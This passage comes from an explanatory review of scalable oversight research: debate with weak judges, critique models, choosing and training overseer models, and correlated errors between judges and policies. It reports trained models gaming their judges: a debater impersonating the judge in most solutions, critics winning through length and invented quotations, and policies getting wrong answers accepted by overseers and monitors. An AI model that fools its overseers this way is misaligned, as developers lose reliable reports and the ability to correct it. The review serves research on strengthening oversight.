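*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of gap across nine tasks, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, compared with judging unaided. When nothing was hidden, on tasks such as mathematics, logic and science questions, the benefit mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 improved slightly, and Gemini Pro 1.0 did not improve significantly. Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did better without the debate, though Gemini Pro 1.5 had no capability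 gap to close because it was judging copies of itself.

Training a policy on debate verdicts would still reinforce fewer of its mistakes than training it on consultancy verdicts. In a variant where the strong model defended the answer it believed, judges in consultancies were about as likely to accept its wrong answers as its right ones. Judges in debates rejected far more of the wrong answers, although they also accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones.

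*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies when debate helps. A strong model wrote a solution, and a second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the paper's version of consultancy, the strong model defended its own solution without a critic, which is a fairer baseline than forcing it to defend a wrong one.

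Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. For each kind of verdict, "correct" or "incorrect",

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of those verdicts that are right and R is the share of such solutions that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy |
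|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2, not significant |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4, not significant |
| Visual logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Visual logic puzzles | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |

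In the three successful pairings, the false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions that the judge rejected hardly changed. The critics in these pairings were better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better at this than the judge, so its critiques added nothing useful.

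Debate's success depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at checking solutions. A generation-verification gap was not enough, since every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the debaters in the two pairings where debate failed.

The judge also has to check the critic's claims. In the successful pairings, judges worked through the problem themselves in at least 90% of their correct verdicts after a debate. The gpt-oss judge did this in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, mostly summarising the two sides' claims instead. Both problems occurred in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which one made debate fail, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A developer with some labelled examples can still test for both problems with little compute before running debates.

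A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit. In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict with further rounds of argument as without them 94% to 99% of the time. This agrees with earlier work on critique models. As Elasky and colleagues summarise it, William Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and Nat McAleese and colleagues in 2024 found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders's group also found that larger models are better critics but write answers that are harder to criticise. Critiques will keep working only if models improve as critics at least as fast as their answers become harder to criticise.

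Some judges are too weak to benefit from debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known science and technology. The debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, but the small Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

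### Training the debaters

Most of these experiments prompted models to debate without training them to win. In 2024, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters but not the judge. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) reports that this made the judge more accurate in debates but not in consultancies. In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan had trained the debaters by reinforcement learning and the judge on labelled examples, with results that Kenton and colleagues call promising. Both projects used QuALITY, where the judge lacks information, so they are weak evidence about whether to train a judge that lacks ability.

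In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weak judge. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting the overseer's errors, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning from an AI model's feedback. One policy, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned both to solve competition-style mathematics problems as "Alice" and to criticise the solutions as "Bob". The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained further and could solve about 66% of the problems. The policy started out solving slightly fewer than the judge but soon overtook it.

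The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes that favoured Alice, and Bob's was the remaining share. The experimenters used the answer key only to measure progress, except in a comparison run where it supplied the reward.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with Bob's critiques | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

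The critiques recovered 45% of the difference between the judge alone and the answer key. Those critiques gained only two percentage points, but the runs differed more after their peaks. Accuracy fell with the judge alone, even as the reward kept rising, but stayed near its peak with Bob. This stability is valuable when there is no ground truth for locating the peak.

To track the judge's reliability, the experimenters used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

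MCC = (RP × WR − WP × RR) / √((RP + WP)(RP + RR)(WR + WP)(WR + RR))

Here RP and RR are the numbers of right answers that the judge passes and rejects, and WP and WR are the corresponding numbers for wrong answers. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. In the earlier example of 100 answers, where the policy learned to get 80% of its wrong answers past the overseer instead of 30%, the coefficient would fall from 0.59 to 0.13. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily with the judge alone and stayed stable for much longer with Bob.

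Without Bob, Alice learned to add text that impersonated the judge or an opponent. Such text appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Bob needed training too, because in preliminary runs a critic with fixed weights did no better than having no critic. But a trained critic can also learn to fool the judge. Without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will usually learn to fool the judge unless the developer restricts them. Bob's prompt also included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but Bob had almost stopped confirming them by late in training because it was rewarded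 only for defeating Alice.

More rounds helped when the judge was very weak. In one variant, the experimenters turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its responses to under fifty words. Letting Alice reply to Bob then raised the policy's accuracy almost to the level it reached with the normal judge and a single critique. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference. The arguments were often bad. Bob made up quotations, and Alice answered in bold type and capital letters.

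A similar experiment in 2026 by Wells and colleagues had a less encouraging result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the policy's accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with false objections. They suggest that the policy had little to learn because the task was too easy for it. Both experiments used mathematics, so neither shows what happens when the judge has to assess something like a research plan.

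Kenton and colleagues also tried giving Bob ground-truth labels while keeping Alice's weights fixed. Bob learned to judge Alice's solutions reasonably well when rewarded for judging them correctly, but made slow progress when rewarded for convincing the weak judge of the correct verdict. A developer who has reliable labels may therefore do better to train the strong model as an overseer than to train it to persuade a weaker one. A developer could also improve the weak judge, as Lang and colleagues did in 2025 by training it on material from strong debaters.

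### Judges who have already made up their minds

People tend to favour evidence for what they already believe (confirmation bias), so a judge who expects a model to be right may miss its mistakes. An early result seemed reassuring. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did better than either the assistant alone or people without it.

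*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed these data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who had longer conversations with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Many people may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the assistant on the rest. This strategy would be more accurate than either the person or the assistant alone, but only while people know things that the model doesn't.

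Recchia and colleagues then gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew the model was usually right, and it was right on three of each person's four questions. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71% after they talked to it, but they would have scored 75% by always agreeing with it. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, although they did better than the other half on the questions the model got wrong. This half's confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. In a second study, participants who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

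Full debates have worked better against prior beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, about half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Consultancy did not help, but debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. These judges lacked knowledge rather than access to a particular text, so the debaters may have helped mainly by supplying facts.

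Combining several people's judgements worked better. When Carro and colleagues gave more weight to the votes of confident judges, the group's accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after. Letting the judges discuss the debate brought no further improvement.

Discussion could even do harm when the judges were models. Carro and colleagues prompted some models to hold true beliefs and others false ones, then put them on panels. When the panel was three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. On panels of seven judges drawn from different models, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. A developer assembling a panel of overseers should therefore avoid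 filling it with copies of one model.

### Arguments too long to check

A strong debater might also make an argument so long or complicated that the judge can't follow it. The original proposal tries to avoid this by having the judge check only a small part. Suppose one debater gives the total of 1,024 receipts and the other says it is wrong. The second debater points to the half that contains the error, then narrows it down by half again and again. After ten steps, the judge only has to look at one receipt.

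Debate works if the honest debater can locate the error. Sometimes the honest debater may be able to tell that a conclusion is false but not which step is wrong, and a dishonest debater can deliberately write arguments like this. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments.

Theoretical work has provided partial answers. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which a dishonest debater gains no advantage from having far more computation than an honest one. Hammond and Adam-Day explain that, under suitable assumptions, the judge can check any computation of practical length (formally, one that takes polynomial time) by consulting human judgement a fixed number of times. In 2025, the same group published a version designed to reduce the danger of obfuscated arguments.

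The experiments with language models have not seriously tested this, because their judges read whole transcripts of short arguments. Khan and colleagues allowed debaters 150 words per argument, and Carro and colleagues allowed 100. Short limits keep a debater from overwhelming the judge with text, but they can leave an honest critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

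## Choosing the overseer's starting weights

Debate and critiques don't change the judge's weights, but a developer who plans to train the overseer must choose which weights to start from. The main options are a smaller or brand-new model, an earlier checkpoint of the policy (weights saved partway through its training), and a copy of the current policy. A copy is as capable as the policy, but it shares the policy's misconceptions and may approve the mistakes it is meant to catch.

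| Start | Compute | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| New model with random weights | Full pretraining before it can judge anything | None |
| Smaller pretrained model | No new pretraining, cheap to run | General knowledge, usually less than the policy has |
| Earlier checkpoint of the policy | No new pretraining, as expensive to run as the policy | What the policy knew at that point |
| Copy of the policy | The same as for a checkpoint | Everything the policy knows, errors included |

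The compute needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its size, so an overseer with 1.5 billion parameters uses about a fifth as much per token as a policy with 7 billion. An overseer copied from the policy uses as much compute as the policy and takes up as much memory again, unless the two share one set of weights, as in DeepSeekMath-V2 and Kimi K2.

### What the starting weights bring

Size is only a rough guide to what an overseer will know. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several open models. Those that started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged mathematics better than those that started from 70-billion-parameter Llama models, because Qwen was already good at mathematics. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that the right starting model could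 improve a reward model by up to 14% over the most common choice.

An overseer also inherits values from its starting weights. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in values between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models to the pretrained models they were built on. The differences remained when both kinds were trained on the same preference data, so training an overseer on good labels does not erase the values it started with.

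Some evidence also favors starting the overseer from weights close to the policy's. Malik's group trained one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training, and decent reward models from its own lineage raised that to about 60. Reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often gave little improvement, even when they scored higher on the benchmark. This happened even though both starting models were built on the same pretrained Llama. Lineage mattered much less when the reward models only had to pick the best of 16 finished answers. In that setting, benchmark scores correlated strongly with the results (0.87 across 113 reward models).

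One possible explanation is that a policy learns from a reward model only if the model gives different scores to the answers that policy writes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), policies learned poorly from even a perfectly accurate reward model when its scores hardly varied, and the best reward model depended on the starting policy. These results favour an earlier checkpoint of the policy. But they come from general chat training, and Malik's group tested only reward models that used the policy's tokenizer, which excluded most unrelated model families.

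### ELECTRA

The clearest early evidence on copying weights comes from *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong et al., 2020), which trained a generator to fill gaps in a text and a discriminator to find the words the generator got wrong. For example, suppose the generator is given "the nurse opened the window" with "opened" hidden, and it guesses "closed". The discriminator reads the completed sentence and should mark "closed" as fake and every other word as original. If the generator guesses "opened", that word also counts as original.

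In the joint procedure, both networks start untrained and learn at every step. Training minimises

total loss = generator's loss + 50 × discriminator's loss

The generator's loss falls as it assigns higher probability to the hidden words, and the discriminator's loss falls as its predictions improve. The generator gets no training signal from the discriminator's predictions.

The two-stage procedure goes in order:

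1. Train the generator alone for a fixed number of steps.
2. Copy its weights into the discriminator, which therefore has to be the same size.
3. Freeze the generator and train the discriminator for the same number of steps.

When Clark and colleagues left out the copying, the discriminator sometimes learned only to label every word original. The generator replaces about 15% of the words. If it guesses 65% of those correctly, only about 5% of the text is fake, and a discriminator that labels every word original is right about 95% of the time. Clark and colleagues suspected that the generator had started too far ahead for the discriminator to learn anything better.

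Copying the weights solved this problem, but the two-stage procedure still did no better than joint training. In joint training the generator starts with nearly random guesses, so the discriminator sees easy fakes first and harder ones later. *Pretraining Text Encoders with Adversarial Mixture of Training Signal Generators* (Meng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) reports that starting with a fully trained generator makes the discriminator significantly worse. Its method mixes fakes of different difficulty and improved on ELECTRA by about one point. A language model is already strong when its reinforcement learning begins, so a developer usually cannot start the overseer on easy fakes, which makes the overseer's starting weights more important.

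Clark and colleagues got the best results with generators a quarter to half the size of the discriminator. A generator as large as the discriminator roughly doubled the compute per step compared with training the generator alone, and may have made the discriminator's task too hard. They also tried having networks of equal size share weights throughout training. Sharing only the numbers that represent each token, a small part of the network, gave nearly all the benefit. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the discriminator scored 83.6 with nothing shared, 84.3 with only those numbers shared, and 84.4 with everything shared.

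Mercier (2021), in *Efficient transfer learning for NLP with ELECTRA*, rebuilt the smallest ELECTRA model and found a sharper limit on generator size. Training worked with a generator a quarter of the discriminator's size. With generators half, three quarters or all of its size, the discriminator collapsed by 10,000 steps and could no longer tell fakes from originals. Clark and colleagues had trained networks of equal size for 500,000 steps, so the limit must depend on details of the setup. Mercier ran each size only once, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also peaked at 10,000 steps.

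ELECTRA's generator was trained to predict the correct word, so its mistakes were not attempts to fool the discriminator, whereas a policy is rewarded for whatever gets past the overseer. Clark and colleagues did try rewarding the generator for fooling the discriminator, but its predictions became less accurate (58% correct instead of 65%) and less varied. ELECTRA therefore shows that a copy can help an overseer get started against a strong opponent, but not that the copy will hold up once the opponent adapts.

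ELECTRA also worked best when the discriminator was two to four times as large as the generator, whereas an overseer that starts behind is often smaller than the model it monitors. The GLUE scores measure how well the discriminator later learned other language tasks, which was its intended use, rather than how well it detected fakes.

### Whether a copy favours its own work

A judge shows self-preference if it rates its own outputs above equally good ones from other models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found this even when judges graded against a fixed list of criteria. On a measure where 1 means no self-preference, judges scored 1.88 for programming answers they recognised as their own.

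Such figures are hard to interpret, because a strong model's answers may deserve their high scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with independent reference verdicts. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge that cannot solve a problem may prefer the wrong answer whoever wrote it, which looks like favouritism when the wrong answer is its own. Once the analysis allowed for this, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings were still statistically significant.

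Telling the judge who wrote something has a clearer effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated selections of story constraints, which have no writing style to recognise. The judges showed no self-preference when the selections were unlabelled. When a label named the author, they gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to the others, whether or not the label was true. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found a similar effect in monitors, which rated identical actions as more correct and less harmful when the conversation presented them as the monitor's own. The effect seemed stronger for poor actions, which a monitor most needs to catch, and reasoning did not remove it.

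A developer can easily avoid the labelling problem by showing the overseer each output in a new conversation without naming its author. This may not make the overseer much better at finding faults. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had a model, identified in the logs as Claude Opus 4.6, look for 150 planted errors in its own code and documents. Its F1 score was 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new one, and the difference was not significant.

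### Errors in common

Hiding which model wrote an answer does not help the overseer catch a mistake that both models would make. In tests by Lu and colleagues, models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checking those of related models, and most from checking those of other model families. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and related models.

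Training Qwen models to reason made them better at solving problems and at checking solutions from other model families, but worse at rejecting their own wrong answers. These models may already do most of the checking they can while solving the problem. Phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 has usually checked its solution once and missed any errors that remain, so a second check by the same weights is unlikely to find them.

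Unrelated models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models shared a developer or architecture, and when they were more accurate. According to Song's account of that work, when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On questions with four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time.

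### Training a policy on its own judgement

Errors that the overseer shares with the policy do the most damage when the policy trains on the overseer's verdicts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on the verdicts. The share of answers it judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The answers became shorter on average and looked tidy, but the arithmetic was wrong.

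Accuracy was that low because Zhou did not let the policy reason before answering. This left many wrong answers to pass. In general,

pass rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

so a judge can overrate a policy that is right 80% of the time by at most 20 points. When the policies could reason and were right 76% to 88% of the time, the difference between pass rate and accuracy was only 9 to 13 points. Self-judgement is therefore most dangerous on tasks that the policy usually fails.

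Consistency training is a broader family of methods that use a model's agreement with itself as the training signal. The model might learn from the answers it is most confident in, its revised drafts, or answers it has rated itself. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on open models they had first trained to misbehave in known ways.

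| Misbehaviour | Runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Acting harmfully in general after training on a narrow set of bad examples | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Relying on misleading patterns in the data | 50% |
| Sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer | 25% |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that is already stable. Sycophantic replies followed nearly the same template each time, while reward hacking attempts varied widely. If a policy has a stable flaw, an overseer that starts as a copy of it probably won't treat the flaw as unusual.

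Their control experiments complicate this explanation. Training a model on one unselected answer per prompt also reduced reward hacking, so the self-judgement was not needed for that benefit. This training did not increase sycophancy, whereas training on revised drafts raised it by 7.8 percentage points. Choosing or revising answers therefore seems to have entrenched the sycophancy. Sycophancy also increased when an external reward model chose the answers, so using a separate judge did not prevent the problem. The effect depended heavily on the starting model. In a comparison of Llama models, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in those that had only been pretrained and hardly changed in those already trained to follow instructions. None of the experiments involved a model that deliberately hides its aims, although Africa and Mani expect such behaviour to be stable as well.

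### Choosing a different family

The obvious way to get different errors is to use a model from another developer, and some results support this. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as graders and found that their sets of errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks. In Song's experiment, one review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, which may simply have been a better reviewer. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, also from another family, did no better than the original model.

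Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why changing family can achieve so little. If two models have false acceptance rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of false claims get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving one model's false acceptance rate to 10% reduces it to 6.3%.

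The two correlations in this example come from Gorbett and colleagues, who measured them within and across model families. They tested 15 open models using probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families was slightly worse. The models judged fixed claims, and their errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges another's answers.

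Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested this choice under training pressure. A Qwen2.5 policy with 0.5 billion parameters learned to solve school mathematics problems. Its only reward came from a judge whose weights stayed fixed. At the start, 80% of correct answers met each judge's pass mark, and the policy had 33% accuracy on new problems.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed at the start | Wrong answers passed in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
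|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 21% |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, from the same family as the policy, was the hardest to fool. Within every family, the larger judge was harder to fool. These judges were all larger than the policy, so these results are weak evidence about an overseer that starts out less capable than the policy. The closest case was a 0.6-billion-parameter judge from the newer Qwen3 family overseeing a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. It ended up passing 99% of wrong answers, about the same as a Qwen2.5 judge of the policy's size. Wang used only a few runs per pairing and one set of easy problems,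 which is too little to separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the capability gap.

Combining judges from different model families did not stop Zhou's policy from getting wrong answers accepted either. After the policy trained on its own verdicts, a Llama judge accepted 57% of its wrong answers and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, although the policy had trained against neither. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges still accepted 55% when the vote had to be unanimous. All three seem to have rewarded answers that looked plausible. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found correlated errors between two kinds of judge and across vendors, though some of these may reflect disagreements among the human raters who supplied the labels.

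### Separate weights and independent labels

Giving the overseer its own weights helps only if they become different enough from the policy's. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how strongly judges favoured models trained on outputs from the judge or a related model. The bias was 23.6% when the judge had written the training data and 19.3% when a descendant of the judge had. It was 8.9% when the data came from another model in the same series and 2.8% when it came from a different series in the same family. An overseer copied from the policy and then lightly trained is probably closer to the descendant than to a model from a different series.

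The same weights can also give much better verdicts if the judge has to work independently. Zhou's judge passed 71.9% of wrong answers when told to redo the calculation and compare results, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's. The false acceptance rate stayed at zero when this procedure supplied the training reward. But the judge could reason and solved about 93% of the problems that the policy got wrong. If a judge works independently, its false acceptance rate can be no higher than its own error rate. That limit guarantees little when the judge fails most of the problems, so an overseer with a real capability gap cannot rely on this method.

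Independent labels have the most direct support, because they add information that neither model had. When Zhou based rewards on the answer key instead of the model's own verdicts, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's pass rate did not diverge from accuracy. In Wang's experiments, rewards from the answer key raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, while no judge produced an average gain above 4 points. The smaller policy did not clearly improve even with the answer key, so the judges cannot explain its failure to improve.

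Labels can also improve an overseer that shares the policy's weights. Chen and colleagues' smallest model became a much better judge of solutions after training on verdicts from an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues found that both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims in their written verdicts, whereas probes trained on labelled examples to read the two models' activations both accepted only 9.1%. The probes were more accurate, but their errors were no less correlated. A copy of the policy is therefore a reasonable starting point for a developer who has reliable labels, provided that some of those labels cover wrong answers that the policy would judge correct.

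A developer can still detect some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", where exactly one is true. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, and the developer doesn't need to know which claim is false. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this test detected 30% to 78% of the shared errors in written verdicts, depending on the dataset. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Training an overseer to answer such pairs consistently makes the test less useful, because nearly all of the overseer's remaining errors will then be of this kind.

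## Distilling an overseer from other models

Once a developer has chosen the overseer's starting weights, the overseer still has to learn to judge. Experts could write example judgements for it, but they are slow and expensive, so another model usually does this. In this kind of distillation, the model that supplies the judgements is the teacher and the overseer is the student. The usual steps are:

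1. Sample answers from the policy, or from models like it, so that the set contains both right and wrong ones.
2. Have the teacher judge each answer, usually with written reasoning before the verdict.
3. Compare the verdicts with ground truth and throw out the judgements that were wrong.
4. Train the student to reproduce the remaining judgements.
5. Optionally, continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student writes its own judgements and earns a reward when a verdict matches the ground truth.

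The ground truth in steps 3 and 5 can make a student better than its teacher. But step 3 doesn't check the reasoning behind a correct verdict. Suppose a teacher judges 1,000 answers, understands 600 of them, and guesses on the other 400, getting half of those right. The filter keeps 800 judgements, a quarter of which are lucky guesses with unsound reasoning. It also removes the 200 cases the teacher got wrong, so the student gets no examples of the errors its teacher misses and may miss them too.

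### Learning from a stronger model

In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter critique model to find the first wrong step in a mathematics solution. The teacher was Qwen2.5-72B, about ten times as large, and the ground truth came from human labels marking each step as right or wrong. The teacher's first critiques often just repeated the solution's reasoning, so the researchers had it critique each step again, either by checking the step another way or by looking for flaws in the first critique. They kept a solution only if the new verdicts matched the human labels on every step, and the teacher then merged each pair of critiques into one.

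This produced about 4,500 critiques of whole solutions. They cover 4,100 wrong steps, 565 of which the teacher had at first approved. Without the second round, the student would have had no examples of errors the teacher first missed. Reinforcement learning followed, with either human or automatic labels.

The student model, DeepCritic, seems to outperform its teacher, Qwen2.5-72B. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) compared critique models on ProcessBench, which tests how well they find the first wrong step. DeepCritic scored 65.6 out of 100, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.2.

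*CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower task of deciding whether a policy's answer to a science question matches a known answer. This can be hard when the two answers are different formulas for the same quantity, so the paper's 4-billion-parameter verifier can run Python code and convert units.

Feng's group started with 1.14 million answers. Three models judged each answer three times, and the group kept the more than 63,000 answers on which the nine verdicts differed. OpenAI's o3, a stronger model, settled the most disputed cases. This reserves o3 for hard cases, but an answer that all nine verdicts got wrong would never reach it.

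Reinforcement learning made the untrained student worse, because it was bad at using the tools. Feng and colleagues first trained it on 29,339 short examples in which using a tool had led to the right verdict, a stage they call the cold start. After this, 76% of the verdicts that used a tool were right. Reinforcement learning on 9,456 hard examples, which o3 had written and the student had failed, raised this to 90%. The student earned 1 point for a right verdict and another half point if it had used a tool, and it lost half a point for a wrong verdict reached without one.

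The finished verifier scored 91.9% on VerifyBench-Hard, a set of difficult cases, while o3 scored 88.7%. A version that gave verdicts without tools or written reasoning scored 85.4%, so the tools probably explain much of the verifier's lead over o3, its teacher.

### Right verdicts with unhelpful critiques

A student can learn to give the right verdict without learning to explain what is wrong. Tang's group had a 32-billion-parameter model critique mathematics solutions and kept about 10,000 critiques with correct verdicts. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on these, then tested it on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They measured how often its verdicts were right and how often the policy, another copy of Qwen2.5-14B, solved the problem after using the critique to revise its answer.

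| Critique model | Right verdicts | Policy's accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.4% |
| Before training | 51.8% | 14.5% |
| After supervised training on the teacher's critiques | 80.6% | 15.0% |
| After reinforcement learning on verdicts | Not reported | 18.5% |
| After further reinforcement learning on verdicts and revisions | Not reported | 21.2% |

Supervised training greatly improved the verdicts but hardly helped the policy. Tang and colleagues found that the critiques often reached the right verdict through shallow reasoning, and that they located errors without saying how to fix them. The 80.6% is also less impressive than it looks, because the policy solved only 14.4% of these problems. If the test solutions were typical of its work, a critique model that rejected every solution would have been right about 86% of the time.

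The last stage of training rewarded critiques for being useful:

reward = 1 if the verdict is right + share of revised solutions that are correct

The second term counts only when the critique model has correctly rejected a wrong solution. It takes a lot of compute, because the policy has to write eight revisions for each critique, so Tang and colleagues used only the verdict reward for the first 600 steps and added the second term for the last 300. In a comparison run that used only the verdict reward throughout, the policy reached 19.6% instead of 21.2%. Most of the improvement over supervised training therefore came from reinforcement learning on verdicts, during which the critiques also became much longer and more detailed.

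How much this matters depends on the overseer's job. If it only supplies a reward, a correct verdict may be enough. If a person or a weaker judge has to act on the critique, as in debate, the explanation matters too.

Tang and colleagues also tried a 14-billion-parameter critique model on a stronger policy, QwQ-32B. The policy wrote 32 answers to each problem, the critique model removed those it judged wrong, and the most common remaining answer became the final answer. This raised accuracy by 1.5 points over a plain majority vote. When QwQ-32B did the filtering itself, the gain was only about 0.4 points.

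### Pooling weak verifiers

A group of mediocre verifiers can be a better teacher than any one of them. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, which combines 33 open reward models and model judges, each with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver had to pick a correct one.

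Simply averaging the verifiers' scores lets the bad ones drown out the good ones. It would be better to give accurate verifiers more weight, but finding out which ones are accurate normally takes many labels. Weaver estimates it from how often the verifiers agree, on the assumption that they make their mistakes independently. If p is the share of answers that are right, and d is a verifier's pass rate for right answers minus its pass rate for wrong ones, the equations behind Weaver imply that for any two verifiers

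share that both pass − product of their overall pass rates = p(1 − p) × d₁ × d₂

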